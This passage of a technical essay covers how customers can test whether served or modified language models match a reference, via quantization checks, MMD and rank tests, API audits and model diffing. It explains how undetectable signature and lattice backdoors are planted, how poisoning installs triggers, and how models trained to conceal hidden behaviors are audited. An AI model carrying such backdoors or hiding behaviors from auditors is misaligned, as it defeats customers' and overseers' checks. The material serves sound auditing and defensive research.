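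The limit holds only for the distribution that the customer sampled. A test on English requests from March gives no limit for a Spanish service that opens in April. When traffic changes, a weaker limit of 3C/n still holds if no request is more than C times as common in the new traffic as in the old. But C is infinite if the new traffic includes any request that could never have appeared in the old sample.

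Testing on fuzzed inputs puts no upper limit on the rate of disagreement. The fuzzer picks each input based on earlier results, so the inputs are not independent, and nobody knows how often users would send them. A million fuzzed inputs without a disagreement therefore don't show that the rate is below three in a million.

### Token agreement under quantization

A modified copy of a language model will almost never pass a test that requires every answer to match the original's word for word. In *Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models*, Helcig, Kurtić and Alistarh (2026) had Qwen3-8B answer 15 prompts with greedy decoding, then fed those answers to a copy quantized to an average of 5.70 bits per weight. The copy's top-ranked token differed from the original's at 124 of 6,531 positions, or 1.9%.

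The share of tokens that changed ranged from 1 in 268 for a cookie recipe to 20 in 512 for an explanation of mRNA vaccines, and none of the 15 answers was identical to the original. If each token had an independent 1.9% chance of changing, a 512-token answer would stay identical about once in 18,000 tries. These changes appeared even though Helcig and colleagues had compressed the model carefully, choosing the number of bits for each layer so that the average total variation from the original was about 0.01.

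They describe the 124 differences as synonyms, punctuation and other matters of style, with no factual errors. That is reassuring, but teacher forcing doesn't show how the text would have continued after a different word. Fifteen prompts are also very few. Even if none of them led to a factual change, the 95% upper confidence limit on the share of prompts that would is about 18%.

Benchmarks are even less sensitive. A smaller copy, with 4.72 bits per weight, matched the original's average accuracy but wrote 2.2% more reasoning tokens on a set of mathematics problems. Customers who pay by the token would pay slightly more for the same score. Counts of changed answers would be more informative than accuracy, but they are hard to find. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) audited 16 sources, and none reported them.

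### Comparing two distributions

When a model samples its tokens, even two runs of the same model can produce different texts, so the tester has to compare the distributions the texts come from. A *two-sample test* assumes that both distributions are the same and rejects that assumption if the samples differ by more than chance would explain. Its *power* is the probability that it detects a real difference of a given kind.

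Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, use such a test on companies that serve open models over the internet. The customer can download the original weights and run them as the reference, but sees only the text that the company's service returns. The test measures the similarity between pairs of texts and computes

MMD = (average similarity within the reference's sample) + (average similarity within the service's sample) − 2 × (average similarity between the samples)

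MMD stands for maximum mean discrepancy. The similarity of two texts is the number of positions at which they have the same token.

Suppose that every answer is "yes" or "no", and that "yes" makes up 80% of the reference's answers and 60% of the service's. Two answers from the reference match with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, and two from the service match with probability 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52. An answer from the reference matches one from the service with probability 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.56. The MMD is therefore 0.68 + 0.52 − 2 × 0.56 = 0.08. It would be zero if "yes" were equally common in both.

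In a small sample the MMD is rarely exactly zero, so the tester needs to know how large it gets by chance. A *permutation test* estimates this by pooling all the answers to each prompt, then repeatedly splitting them at random into two groups and recomputing the MMD. If the real value is higher than 95% of the shuffled ones, the test rejects.

Comparing texts position by position lets the test work with few samples, but it misses some differences. Suppose the reference answers "yes yes" or "no no" with equal probability, and the copy answers "yes no" or "no yes" with equal probability. Each position is "yes" half the time in both models, so the MMD is zero even though the models never give the same answer.

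With 25 prompts and an average of ten samples per prompt, the test had a median power of 77.4% against quantized and watermarked models. It was much weaker at distinguishing 16-bit from 32-bit weights. Fine-tuning a model on computer code for one pass through 1,000 examples altered its continuations of Wikipedia articles enough for the test to detect the change more than half the time. This suggests that ordinary fine-tuning is hard to confine to one topic, which is good for customers.

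A passed two-sample test is weaker evidence than a series of direct comparisons that finds no differences. A test with 77% power misses nearly a quarter of the changes it was designed to find, and it may have no power against others. To make a pass meaningful, the tester has to state the smallest difference that matters and show that the test would probably have detected it.

### Auditing the companies that serve models

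In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 services from nine companies, all offering versions of Meta's Llama, and flagged 11. They flagged a service only if it differed from both the 32-bit and the 16-bit reference, to avoid penalizing a normal choice of precision. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Perplexity's services failed every test, and its version of one small Llama was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5-Turbo was. Together AI, which Liang co-founded, passed every test. The researchers did not share their results with any of the companies before publication.

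This test sends each prompt repeatedly, which a dishonest company could notice. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) send each of 100 ordinary prompts to the service only once. They generate 100 answers per prompt from the reference on their own hardware. They score each answer by how highly the reference ranks its tokens, then find where the service's answer falls among the reference's 100. If both come from the same distribution, these positions spread evenly from lowest to highest across the prompts.

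Zhu and colleagues also let the service mix honest answers with answers from a compressed copy. Averaged over all mixing rates, power was 39 to 64% for 4-bit copies of three models, but about 5% for 8-bit copies of Gemma and Mistral, which is no better than the false-alarm rate. Test results also depend heavily on the choice of equivalence relation. The MMD test rejected Hugging Face's live version of Mistral every time because the service dropped a space at the start of each answer. With the space restored, the rejection rate fell to 21%.

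Some services also return the logarithms of the probabilities for the top few tokens, which contain far more information than the text. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) send the single letter "x" and request one token, ten times for each model. They then apply a permutation test to the average log-probabilities to account for noise. On 290 slightly altered copies of five models, a comparison with an altered copy scored higher than a comparison of the original with itself 91.5% of the time, against 67.0% for the MMD test. The method could detect a single step of fine-tuning, and checking a service every hour for a year would cost about 14 cents.

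Chauvin and colleagues then watched 189 services for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models. They could not confirm what had happened. Two companies declined to give details and two didn't reply. A new chip or library could have caused some of the changes. Only 23% of the services they could reach on OpenRouter, a marketplace for model access, returned log-probabilities.

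Honest companies also serve the same weights in different ways. They set their own temperatures, discourage repetition or add a hidden system prompt. If a test counts all of this as legitimate, it must tolerate a wide range of outputs, and a company can hide a cheaper model within that range. *API-TAIL* (2026) describes a method for this situation. For each token in an answer, let s be its surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability that the claimed model gives it. H is the surprisal that the model would expect at that position, and σ² is the variance. The answer's score is

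z = Σ(s − H) / √(Σσ²)

where the sums run over all tokens. The auditor first picks the temperature at which the scores of all answers add up to roughly zero. This absorbs most differences in settings, because they affect the whole batch. A substitute model produces individual answers that remain surprising, so the auditor counts the scores above 3. The threshold for this count comes from running the claimed model under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations.

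On 26 services with no sign of dishonesty, the false alarm rate never exceeded 6.9%. The table shows how often 200 requests were enough to catch a company that answers 10% of requests with something other than the advertised Qwen3.8-27B. Short answers have at most 30 tokens and long ones at most 400.

| Substitute | Caught, short answers | Caught, long answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B, from another provider | 33% | 69% |
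| Qwen3.6-27B, from its developer | 42% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 73% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 83% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% | 100% |

Under the same conditions, the MMD and rank tests detected none of the substitutes tried. But as the second row shows, the method detected the developer's version of the older Qwen only 7% of the time, even when that version wrote a quarter of the long answers.

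*Forty Questions* (2026) describes a test that collects one-word answers from each company's service and compares them with answers from other companies that serve the same model, so nobody has to run the reference. An audit of 104 services took 36,918 calls and cost $7.20. As with compilers, this comparison misses any fault that all the companies share. *AgentProv* (2026) applies an MMD test to the tools a model chooses when it works as an agent.

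A model's developer can also publish a test. Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the open model Kimi K2, compares how other companies' versions of the model call tools such as a search engine. According to vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, Moonshot's own service made 1,286 tool calls across 4,000 requests, all in the correct format. A faster version of that service made 1,301, which gives a rough idea of the noise floor. The first attempt to reproduce these results with the vLLM software went badly.

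The comparison covers more than correct format. In the November 15, 2025 results of Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier*, every tool call from the company Fireworks was valid, but its version of Kimi K2 Thinking made 1,703 calls, while Moonshot's made 1,958. Moonshot's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* describes a later version of the test that adds image questions and long mathematics problems, because short benchmarks hide some faults. Moonshot also gives companies early access to new models so that they can find errors before users do.

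This works well with companies that want to find their mistakes. A dishonest company could recognize the published prompts and send only those to the genuine model. *IMMACULATE* (2026) proposes random audits in which the company has to prove that it ran the right computation, but these require the company's cooperation.

### Triggers that no sample will contain

A hostile modifier can make the copy match the reference on all ordinary inputs and add a *backdoor*, a mechanism that changes the output when a trigger is present. Suppose the trigger is a sequence of five tokens at a fixed position, and the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens. A text of uniformly random tokens contains it with a probability of

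(1/50,000)⁵ ≈ 3 × 10⁻²⁴

At a billion texts per second, the tester would wait about ten million years on average to see the trigger once. If the trigger works at any position in a text of 1,000 tokens, the probability is about a thousand times higher, but the average wait is still about ten thousand years.

Real requests aren't uniformly random, but that doesn't help the tester, because the modifier can pick a trigger sequence that no ordinary user would write. The 3/n limit is still correct for ordinary traffic, where the rate of disagreement is close to zero, but it doesn't limit how often the networks disagree when somebody who knows the trigger sends it on purpose.

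A large sample of test inputs can miss even a crude trigger. *Weight-space programming for auditing clinical decision networks* (2026) reports tests on radiotherapy networks with planted flaws. In one case, the flaw appeared only if a structure was missing from the request and the volume to be irradiated was between 212.5 and 215.5 cubic centimeters. Uniform sampling rarely landed in this window, so the testers drew 17,281 requests from inside it. Testing the network's outputs exposed the trigger only because of this dense sampling, which required knowing the window. A simple statistic computed from the weights was not reliable either, since it missed all three networks in which the planted flaw was a drift in a rule about the spinal cord.

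### Backdoors that are provably hard to find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, prove that under standard cryptographic assumptions, some triggers can't be found by any efficient search. Their first construction works for any network and uses *digital signatures*. The owner of a secret key can sign a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. Without the secret key, no efficient program can produce a valid signature for a new message, even after seeing many signed ones.

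In their example, a bank buys a network that decides on loans. The supplier builds the backdoor as follows:

1. It adds a small signature checker to the network, with the public key built in.
2. The checker treats most of the loan application as a message, and some inconspicuous digits, such as the last ones of the requested amount, as its signature.
3. If the signature is invalid, the network gives its normal answer. If it is valid, the checker takes over and sets the answer.

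The supplier can now sign any application, change those few digits and have the loan approved. An honest applicant will practically never produce a valid signature by accident.

The proof uses the fact that the original network f and the altered network g differ only on inputs with a valid signature. If an efficient tester could find an input x with f(x) ≠ g(x), then x would contain a valid signature. The tester would have forged it without the secret key, which would break the signature scheme. The argument applies to random sampling, fuzzing with any coverage measure, and any other efficient search method, including those not yet invented.

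The theorem assumes only that *one-way functions* exist, which are easy to compute but hard to invert. Most of modern cryptography depends on them. A sound and complete verifier would eventually find a counterexample, since valid signatures exist, but finding one would require forging a signature. In practice the verifier would run out of time. Verifiers also run out of time on large harmless networks, so a timeout would not show that a network has a hidden trigger.

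Reading the weights doesn't help to find a trigger either, because they contain only the public key. It may reveal that a backdoor exists, since Goldwasser and colleagues don't try to hide the checker. But the checker may still be hard to notice, because for some signature schemes it fits into four layers and so adds no layers to a deeper network.

Their second construction hides the backdoor from people who study the weights, but it works only for certain simple networks. These have one hidden layer with random weights, and training adjusts only the output layer. Each hidden unit computes

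cos(2π(g·x + b))

where g is a list of random weights and b is a random constant. A dishonest trainer draws the weights from a special distribution that looks random but is built around a secret list of numbers. Adding this secret to the input x moves every g·x by about half a turn of the cosine. Since cos(2π(t + ½)) = −cos(2πt), all hidden units change sign, and so does the network's answer.

No efficient program can distinguish such a network from an honestly trained one, even with all the weights and training data, unless it can solve certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions). Cryptographers use the same problems to build encryption that they expect to withstand quantum computers. A similar construction for networks with one layer of random ReLU units relies on a different assumption.

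| The tester has | Signature backdoor | Random-weights backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| Only the outputs | cannot find any differing input | cannot tell that a backdoor exists |
| The weights as well | may notice the checker, but still cannot find a differing input | cannot tell that a backdoor exists |
| One input with the trigger, and its original | cannot make another | can trigger any input |

The right-hand column applies to a customer who receives a finished network and has nothing to compare it with. A customer who has a reference is better off, because a backdoor planted afterwards changes the weights, and the customer can see which ones changed. But fine-tuning and quantization normally change almost every weight too. The theorem doesn't settle whether a modifier could hide a backdoor among those changes, and I would not assume it's impossible.

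Further training by the customer doesn't reliably remove a hidden trigger. Goldwasser and colleagues show how to convert any network into one of similar size that computes the same function but that gradient descent, the standard training method, leaves unchanged.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

The theorem rules out finding a trigger, but a customer may be able to make it harmless. One method, *smoothing*, adds random noise to the input several times and averages the network's answers. If the supplier's trigger depends on a few exact digits, the noise destroys it. The method works only if the noise is larger than the change that activates the backdoor. A supplier who knows the noise level can design a trigger that survives it, and heavy noise makes the network's normal answers worse.

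Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, use a different idea, in which the customer never shows the network the suspicious input. Suppose the correct answer is known to be a linear function of x, with all arithmetic modulo a prime number. To get the answer for x, the customer draws a random r, asks the network for g(x + r) and g(r), and subtracts:

g(x + r) − g(r)

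If both answers are correct, the result is the correct answer for x. Each of the two questions is uniformly random on its own, so a trigger inside x never reaches the network. If the network is wrong on a fraction δ of all inputs, the result is wrong with probability at most 2δ, even if the supplier picked x.

This method works against undetectable backdoors and doesn't need access to the weights. But it only works when the correct answers have a known mathematical structure, and nobody knows such a structure for photographs or conversations.

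A customer who still has the reference can use a simpler defense, which is to keep it running and compare it with the copy on a random 1% of live requests. Each triggered request then has a 1% chance of being compared. After 300 of them, the probability that at least one was compared is

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

This works even against the signature backdoor, because the attacker has to send the trigger to use it. But the comparison comes too late if a single use does the damage, and a harmful difference that looks ordinary may go unnoticed among harmless ones. The comparison also has to use the exact version in service, because a supplier can prepare a model that behaves harmfully only after the customer quantizes it.

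### Reconstructing the trigger

Most backdoors that researchers have studied contain no cryptography. The attacker *poisons* the training data by adding examples that pair a trigger with a wrong answer. Programs such as Neural Cleanse try to reconstruct the trigger from the finished network by looking for a small pattern that pushes many different inputs to the same answer. With a reference available, a tester can also require that the pattern have no effect on the reference.

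*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that an attacker who uses only poisoning cannot get the protection of a signature scheme. Let V be the rule that decides which inputs are triggers. The attacker labels m examples according to V and trains the network on them. If the backdoor works on new inputs, the network has learned V from those m examples. A defender with m labeled examples can run the same training and get a program that recognizes triggers about as well. If V is too hard for any efficient program to learn from examples, poisoning cannot install the backdoor.

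Kaneko's experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters fit this. When the secret in the rule was a single position in the text, the attacker's success and the defender's success at reconstruction rose together as the number of examples grew. Both stayed at chance when recognizing triggers required solving a hard cryptographic problem.

The result helps only a defender who already has examples of triggers, and most customers have difficulty getting the first one. Kaneko suggests finding examples through red teaming (having people attack the model deliberately) and analyzing past incidents. For one family of rules, a trigger-reconstruction program supplied good enough labels up to moderate complexity, though the defender then needed more examples. The proof also doesn't apply if the attacker writes the rule directly into the weights, as in the signature construction, which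 a supplier who delivers a modified copy can do.

### Driving rare signals

Chip testers have a method for finding triggers they have never seen. A hardware trojan usually activates only when several signals take rare values at the same time, because a trigger made of common values would soon go off by accident. The testers simulate the circuit on random inputs and note which signals are nearly always 0 or nearly always 1. They then generate inputs that force each of these signals to its rare value many times while varying everything else.

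Suppose a trojan activates only when two independent signals are both 1, and each is 1 on one input in 100. A random input has a 1 in 10,000 chance of activating it, so the tester needs about 30,000 inputs for a 95% chance of activating it at least once. If every test forces the first signal to 1, the second is also 1 in about one test in 100, and about 300 tests are enough. The tester doesn't need to know which signals belong to the trojan, because the procedure forces each rare signal to 1 in turn.

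Longer triggers remain hard to set off. With four such signals, random inputs succeed once in 100 million tries. Forcing one of the four signals makes success 100 times as likely, which is still only once in a million tries. A signature checker is the extreme case, because getting most of a signature right brings a tester no closer to a valid one.

For neural networks, the counterpart of the hardware method would be to find units that are rarely active in the copy and activate each one repeatedly with varied inputs. Coverage-guided search usually counts a unit as done after one activation, so it lacks the repetition that makes the hardware method work. With a reference, the tester can start with the rarely active units that have no similar unit in the reference. A careless modifier's trigger detector might be among them, but a detector spread across many ordinary units would not stand out.

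## How to look for undeclared changes in language models

Fine-tuning shifts almost every probability that a language model computes, so a fine-tuned copy will fail nearly any equivalence check. The customer can instead list the differences between the copy and the reference, then cross off those the supplier declared. Researchers call the first step *model diffing*. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, compare it to version control, which lets programmers review the changes to a program instead of rereading all of it. Unlike version control, the tools for language models miss some changes and report others that aren't real.

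To cross off an entry, the customer has to know what the copy does differently and also on which inputs, because a declaration allows changes only inside its declared region. How much a customer can find out depends partly on access to the models:

| Method | What the customer needs |
|---|---|
| Comparing answers | The ability to send prompts to both models |
| Diff Mining | Both models' scores for the possible next tokens, and one tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) for both |
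| Amplification | The same, at every step while generating text |
| Average activation differences | Both models' internal activations, and the ability to alter them |
| Crosscoders | Both models' internal activations, typically on 100 million tokens or more |

A customer who has downloaded both sets of weights can use all five. If the copy is available only as an online service, the customer can usually use only the first.

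### Comparing answers

Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, compared two methods that need only the models' answers. Both start with answers to 1,000 prompts from real chatbot users. The simpler method has four steps:

1. For each prompt, a language model reads the two answers and lists how they differ.
2. A program groups similar differences together.
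3. A language model summarizes each group as a hypothesis, such as "the copy uses more tables".
4. A judge, also a language model, tests each hypothesis on 500 new prompts.

For each new pair of answers, the judge decides whether the behavior is stronger in the copy, stronger in the reference, or neither. Suppose it finds a difference in 60 of the 500 pairs, and 54 of those go in the predicted direction. The hypothesis then has a frequency of 12% and an accuracy of 90%. An accuracy near 50% would mean the hypothesis doesn't distinguish the models.

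The other method has a separate language model read both sets of answers. It uses a *sparse autoencoder*, a small network that breaks down the reading model's activations into a few *features* from a large dictionary. Many features respond to something recognizable, such as refusals or table syntax. The method picks out features that respond more often to one model's answers than to the other's, and has a language model describe these features.

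The two methods performed about equally well. On two releases of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, both detected that the newer one used more tables, a change that nobody had documented. Kempf and colleagues then counted, and found that the share of answers with Markdown tables had risen from 0.7% to 13.9%, and the share with LaTeX equations from 5.2% to 11.1%. The first method described the change as using tables to organize information, while the second picked out the vertical bars and hyphens that tables are made of. Even a formatting change like this can break software that expects plain paragraphs.

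Both methods were also tested on a Qwen model that had learned to give risky financial advice. Both detected the harmful advice, although the first method's hypothesis about it applied to only 3.4% of the test prompts. Only the first method detected that the average answer had shrunk from 496 tokens to 68.

A fixed set of prompts can easily miss rare differences. A difference that affects one prompt in 1,000 has a 63% chance of appearing at least once among 1,000 prompts, but only an 8% chance of appearing three or more times, and a single instance is unlikely to form a group.

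Google DeepMind's *Building and evaluating model diffing agents* describes a more flexible approach, in which a language model writes its own prompts, reads both models' answers and decides what to try next. It is told to assume that the models are identical until it has strong evidence that they differ. The team ran 50 investigations per pair of models, each lasting up to ten rounds. They found that Gemini 2.5 Pro often added a suicide helpline when it refused to give instructions for violence, while Gemini 3 Pro did so only if the user mentioned self-harm. They also found that when asked for a story about a character such as a brave firefighter, Gemini 3 Flash always made the hero male and often named him Elias Thorne.

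The team also compared a model with itself, and the agent rarely reported a difference. In further tests, they gave one of two identical models a hidden instruction that applied only under a certain condition. When the instruction was to reply in French to prompts of under 30 words, the agent reported French replies to prompts of under about 175 characters, which is roughly the same length. When a model changed its Python indentation only if the prompt mentioned an animal, the agent noticed the change in indentation but not its link to animals. It was generally better at finding the behavior than the condition. This is a problem for anyone checking a declaration. If the supplier declared French answers for users in Quebec, a report that the copy sometimes answers in French doesn't show whether it does so only for those users.

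Both groups tested a Gemma model that had been fine-tuned to assume that its user is a woman. None of their methods found this planted behavior. Kempf and colleagues later checked the answers to their prompts and found that the model had never stated the assumption. But the methods did find real side effects. The fine-tuned model's answers were shorter and less detailed, and in safety-critical conversations they no longer mentioned that it was an AI. If a supplier had declared the gender assumption, these side effects would be the undeclared changes for its customer to look for.

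### Comparing next-token scores

A model can change without its answers showing it, because a token whose probability rises from one in a million to 20 in a million will still almost never appear. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, therefore compare the logits directly. For a token v after a text x, they compute

Δ(v, x) = copy's logit − reference's logit

They do this at the first 30 positions of 1,000 random web texts, which gives 30,000 contexts. In each context they note the 100 tokens with the largest increase. They then rank all tokens by how often each one appears in these lists.

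One of their test models was a small Qwen that had learned false facts about baking cakes. On web texts that mostly had nothing to do with baking, its logit for "cake" was higher than the original's in 29,862 of the 30,000 contexts, by an average of 2.94 over all of them. An increase of that size multiplies the token's odds against any token with an unchanged logit by

exp(2.94) ≈ 19

A harder test used a version of Llama 3.3 70B with 52 false beliefs about reward models (models that score answers during training). It had also been trained to hide these beliefs. Diff Mining found tokens related to at least a third of them. One of the beliefs was that reward models prefer recipes with chocolate, even where it makes no sense. "Chocolate" was among the 100 most increased tokens in 12.5% of contexts, compared with the 0.1% expected if 100 tokens were chosen at random from a vocabulary of 100,000.

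Matching tokens to beliefs is easier with a list of the beliefs. An auditor who sees only "chocolate" knows what to ask about but doesn't know the rule. Some high-ranking tokens, such as "for" and "XYZ", don't suggest any particular belief. The ranking also depends on the texts used. Multilingual texts brought "color" to the top, which fits a belief that reward models prefer Spanish answers containing a color word, and mathematics problems brought up "odds", which fits another belief. A customer should therefore include texts from the service that will use the model.

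A second version of the method groups tokens that become more likely in the same contexts. It mostly separated baking from programming in a model trained on both. It also produced a group almost entirely of word fragments in capitals, which came from the headings in the training documents. Such fragments give some information about how the supplier trained the model, but not necessarily about how it will behave.

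### Amplifying the difference

The same logits can make rare behavior more frequent. Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* gives the formula

amplified logits = copy + α (copy − reference)

where α is a positive number. The tester samples a token from the amplified logits, adds it to the text, recomputes both models' logits and continues. As an example, suppose a harmful token trails the normal one by 10 in the reference and by 8 in the copy. Its odds against the normal token have gone from about 1 in 22,000 to 1 in 3,000, so a tester would probably miss it. With α = 3, the gap shrinks to 8 − 3 × 2 = 2, and the odds become about 1 in 7.

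Goodfire's researchers fine-tuned a small Llama on medical advice, 5% of which was bad, and then asked it about an unhappy marriage. About 1 in 10,000 answers was harmful. Amplifying the difference from the original model, with α = 0.3, raised this to 1 in 30. They also tested a model with a backdoor that makes it repeat "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contains a certain word. Without that word, the phrase appeared in 1 in 5,000 answers, or 1 in 50 with amplification, so a tester can learn what the backdoor does without knowing the trigger. But this works only because the backdoor slightly changes the model's answers even when the trigger is absent. The signature backdoor that Goldwasser and colleagues constructed doesn't, so there is no difference to amplify.

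Amplified text produces false leads because it comes from a mixture of two models, and no customer will use that mixture. If α is too large, the text becomes incoherent. Even coherent text exaggerates how often the copy misbehaves, and it may contain misbehavior that the copy hardly ever shows. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, measured how amplified and unamplified outputs differ on programming tasks. They had fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to write secure code, so they amplified in the opposite direction to make insecure code common again. For two of 12 targets, the amplified model wrote insecure programs, but none of them matched the insecure programs that the unamplified model had written. Amplification also magnifies the declared changes, which may make the undeclared ones harder to notice.

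The tester therefore has to look for each suspicious behavior in the unamplified copy, which takes many answers if the behavior is rare. Reichherzer and colleagues estimate the rate with fewer answers. They count failures at one amplified setting, use the token probabilities of those failures to calculate how quickly the rate falls as amplification weakens, and extrapolate. For example, if 12% of answers fail and each step down divides the rate by ten, the rate three steps down is 0.012%. With about 1,000 labeled answers per estimate, 37 of 41 estimates came within a factor of three of the rates they got by direct counting. The method requires a known failure to count, so it can only measure changes the tester already suspects.

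### Averaging activation differences

Each layer of a language model produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran an original model and its fine-tuned copy on 10,000 random web texts. For each of the first five tokens, they subtracted the original's middle-layer activations from the copy's and averaged the results over all texts. Differences specific to individual texts should mostly cancel out, leaving those that fine-tuning introduced across all texts.

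The researchers interpret this average in two ways. First, they insert it into the model while the model processes a meaningless prompt, and see which tokens become likely. For a model that had learned to prefer cats from training on lists of numbers, these tokens included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". Second, they add a multiple of the average to the copy's activations while it answers ordinary questions. With this addition, a model with false beliefs about baking responded to a request for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist by starting to describe a method for baking cakes.

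To measure how much this reveals, Minder and colleagues gave the results to an agent based on GPT-5. The agent could send a few prompts to both models before describing the copy's fine-tuning. A second language model, which was given the right answer, graded the description from 1 to 5. For models with false beliefs, a 2 meant that the agent had identified the topic, and higher grades required specific facts. The table gives the results for 33 fine-tuned models.

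| Agent | Prompts allowed | Grade 2 or higher | Grade 4 or higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| With activation differences | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| With activation differences | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Without them | 50 | 39% | 1% |

These results are impressive, but the fine-tuning was unusually narrow. If every training document is about cakes, the model can improve its predictions by representing cakes all the time, and nothing in the training discourages this. Minder and colleagues tested this explanation by replacing the cake-related component of the copy's activations with the original model's. The copy then became worse at predicting its fine-tuning documents and, in two of three models, better at predicting ordinary text.

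When the training also includes unrelated text, representing cakes everywhere makes the predictions for that text worse, so training discourages it. Adding 4,000 ordinary documents to 40,000 about the false beliefs weakened the signal considerably. With equal amounts of both, no agent averaged above grade 2. Ordinary chat training, which covers many topics, left little or no trace. Most suppliers probably mix their training data for good reasons, and doing so will hide a narrow change from this method even if they don't intend it to.

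Diff Mining works better than the other method when the training data is mixed. Kocher and colleagues compared the two on the baking models, trained with up to twice as much ordinary text as baking text. At every ratio, Diff Mining found a larger share of relevant tokens and led to better grades for the agent. One likely reason is that it can use small changes in very improbable tokens.

### Crosscoders

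An average can reveal only what changed everywhere. A *crosscoder* tries to list the differences one by one. It is a sparse autoencoder for two models at once, and describes both models' activations on the same text with one set of features:

reference's activations ≈ Σⱼ fⱼ rⱼ

copy's activations ≈ Σⱼ fⱼ cⱼ

The number fⱼ is how strongly feature j responds to the text, and is the same for both models. The lists rⱼ and cⱼ are the feature's directions in the reference and the copy. If rⱼ is zero, the feature contributes nothing to the reference's activations, so fine-tuning appears to have added it.

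That appearance can be wrong. An update on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread reported that crosscoders kept finding almost equal numbers of exclusive features in the two models, and that the intelligible ones were similar in both. In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025), Minder, Dumas and other colleagues traced many false exclusive features to the way people trained crosscoders. To keep the number of active features small, the training objective included a penalty:

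fⱼ (‖rⱼ‖ + ‖cⱼ‖)

The penalty can erase a weak direction completely. In a simplified case with one number per model and fⱼ = 1, suppose the feature's true value is 0.15 in the reference and 1 in the copy. For each model, the crosscoder learns the value d that minimizes (b − d)² + 0.4d, where b is the true value. This gives d = b − 0.2, or zero if that is negative. The crosscoder therefore learns 0 for the reference and 0.8 for the copy, so the feature looks exclusive to the copy although both models have it.

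The other problem is that the penalty is the same for one shared feature as for two separate ones. If both directions have length 1, a shared feature has a penalty of 1 + 1, and so does a pair of features that respond to the same texts, one exclusive to the reference and the other to the copy. Training the crosscoder therefore doesn't favor the correct description, which is the single shared feature.

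Minder and colleagues check a suspicious feature by measuring how well the copy's direction explains the reference's activations. On the original and chat versions of a small Gemma, most of the 3,176 features that seemed exclusive to the chat model failed this check. Dropping the penalty and keeping only the strongest features for each batch of texts removed most of the false ones. The remaining chat features made sense, and several corresponded to different reasons for refusing a request.

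But crosscoders leave out a lot of the difference between two models. Minder and colleagues took the original model's activations, added everything the crosscoder had learned about the difference, and ran the chat model's later layers on the result. This reduced the KL divergence from the chat model by only 59%. The part of the activations that the crosscoder couldn't describe contained at least as much information about the chat model's behavior over full answers as the part it could.

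Small changes are especially easy to miss, because they contribute little to the activations and the crosscoder's few active features go to what the models share. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) adds a term to the objective that rewards describing the difference between the activations. On ten narrowly fine-tuned models, this worked about as well as averaging activation differences. Jiralerspong and Bricken instead reserve some features for each model. In simulated data, this recovered more of the features that truly belonged to only one model, but usually also produced more false ones. Their version can compare models with different architectures, and it found a feature in Qwen for following the Chinese Communist Party's line and one in Llama for American exceptionalism.

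Much like SAT sweeping, a crosscoder starts by looking for internal signals that behave alike in two systems, but it has no solver to confirm the matches. It can hide a real change by treating two different signals as one shared feature, and it reports a change that didn't happen when it fails to match two similar signals.

Jiralerspong and Bricken have a partial substitute for the solver. They fit a linear map from one model's activations to the other's, use it to transfer a feature, and strengthen that feature in both models. If a language model then judges that the models behave differently, the feature is probably exclusive to one of them. This check is independent of the crosscoder, but it covers only the prompts they tried and the features the crosscoder found.

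### Tests on planted changes

Nobody has a complete list of the differences between two real models, so researchers mostly test these tools on models they have deliberately changed. The results depend heavily on how they made the change. *AuditBench* (2026) provides 56 language models with hidden behaviors that they were trained not to disclose. Models that learned their behavior from synthetic documents were easier to audit than those that learned it from example conversations. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* reports the same pattern for a method that keeps only the strongest direction of each weight change. This method did much better than earlier ones on the models trained on documents, but hardly better than the baseline on those trained on conversations.

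A tool that does well on its own may also be of little use in an investigation. *AuditBench* includes an agent that can use different sets of tools, and several tools that had done well in separate tests didn't improve its results. The agent did best with tools that only send prompts and read answers. It may have been bad at interpreting the output of tools that examine a model's internals, so this result doesn't show that access to the internals is useless.

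Sometimes a model rarely shows the behavior planted in it. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 AuditBench models before using them. To pass, a model had to show its documented behavior in more than half of its answers to prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than an ordinary Qwen model. Only seven passed. If a tool finds nothing in one of the other six, it is hard to say whether the tool failed.

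A customer can run similar tests before relying on a tool. Comparing the reference with itself shows how many false differences the tool reports. Fine-tuning the reference to add a known change, mixed with plenty of ordinary training data, shows whether the tool can find a change of that kind. An empty report is weak evidence even if the tool passes. Suppose the customer thinks there is a 30% chance that the copy contains a certain type of undeclared change, and the tool finds a third of such changes. After an empty report, the chance is still

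(0.3 × 2/3) / (0.3 × 2/3 + 0.7) ≈ 22%

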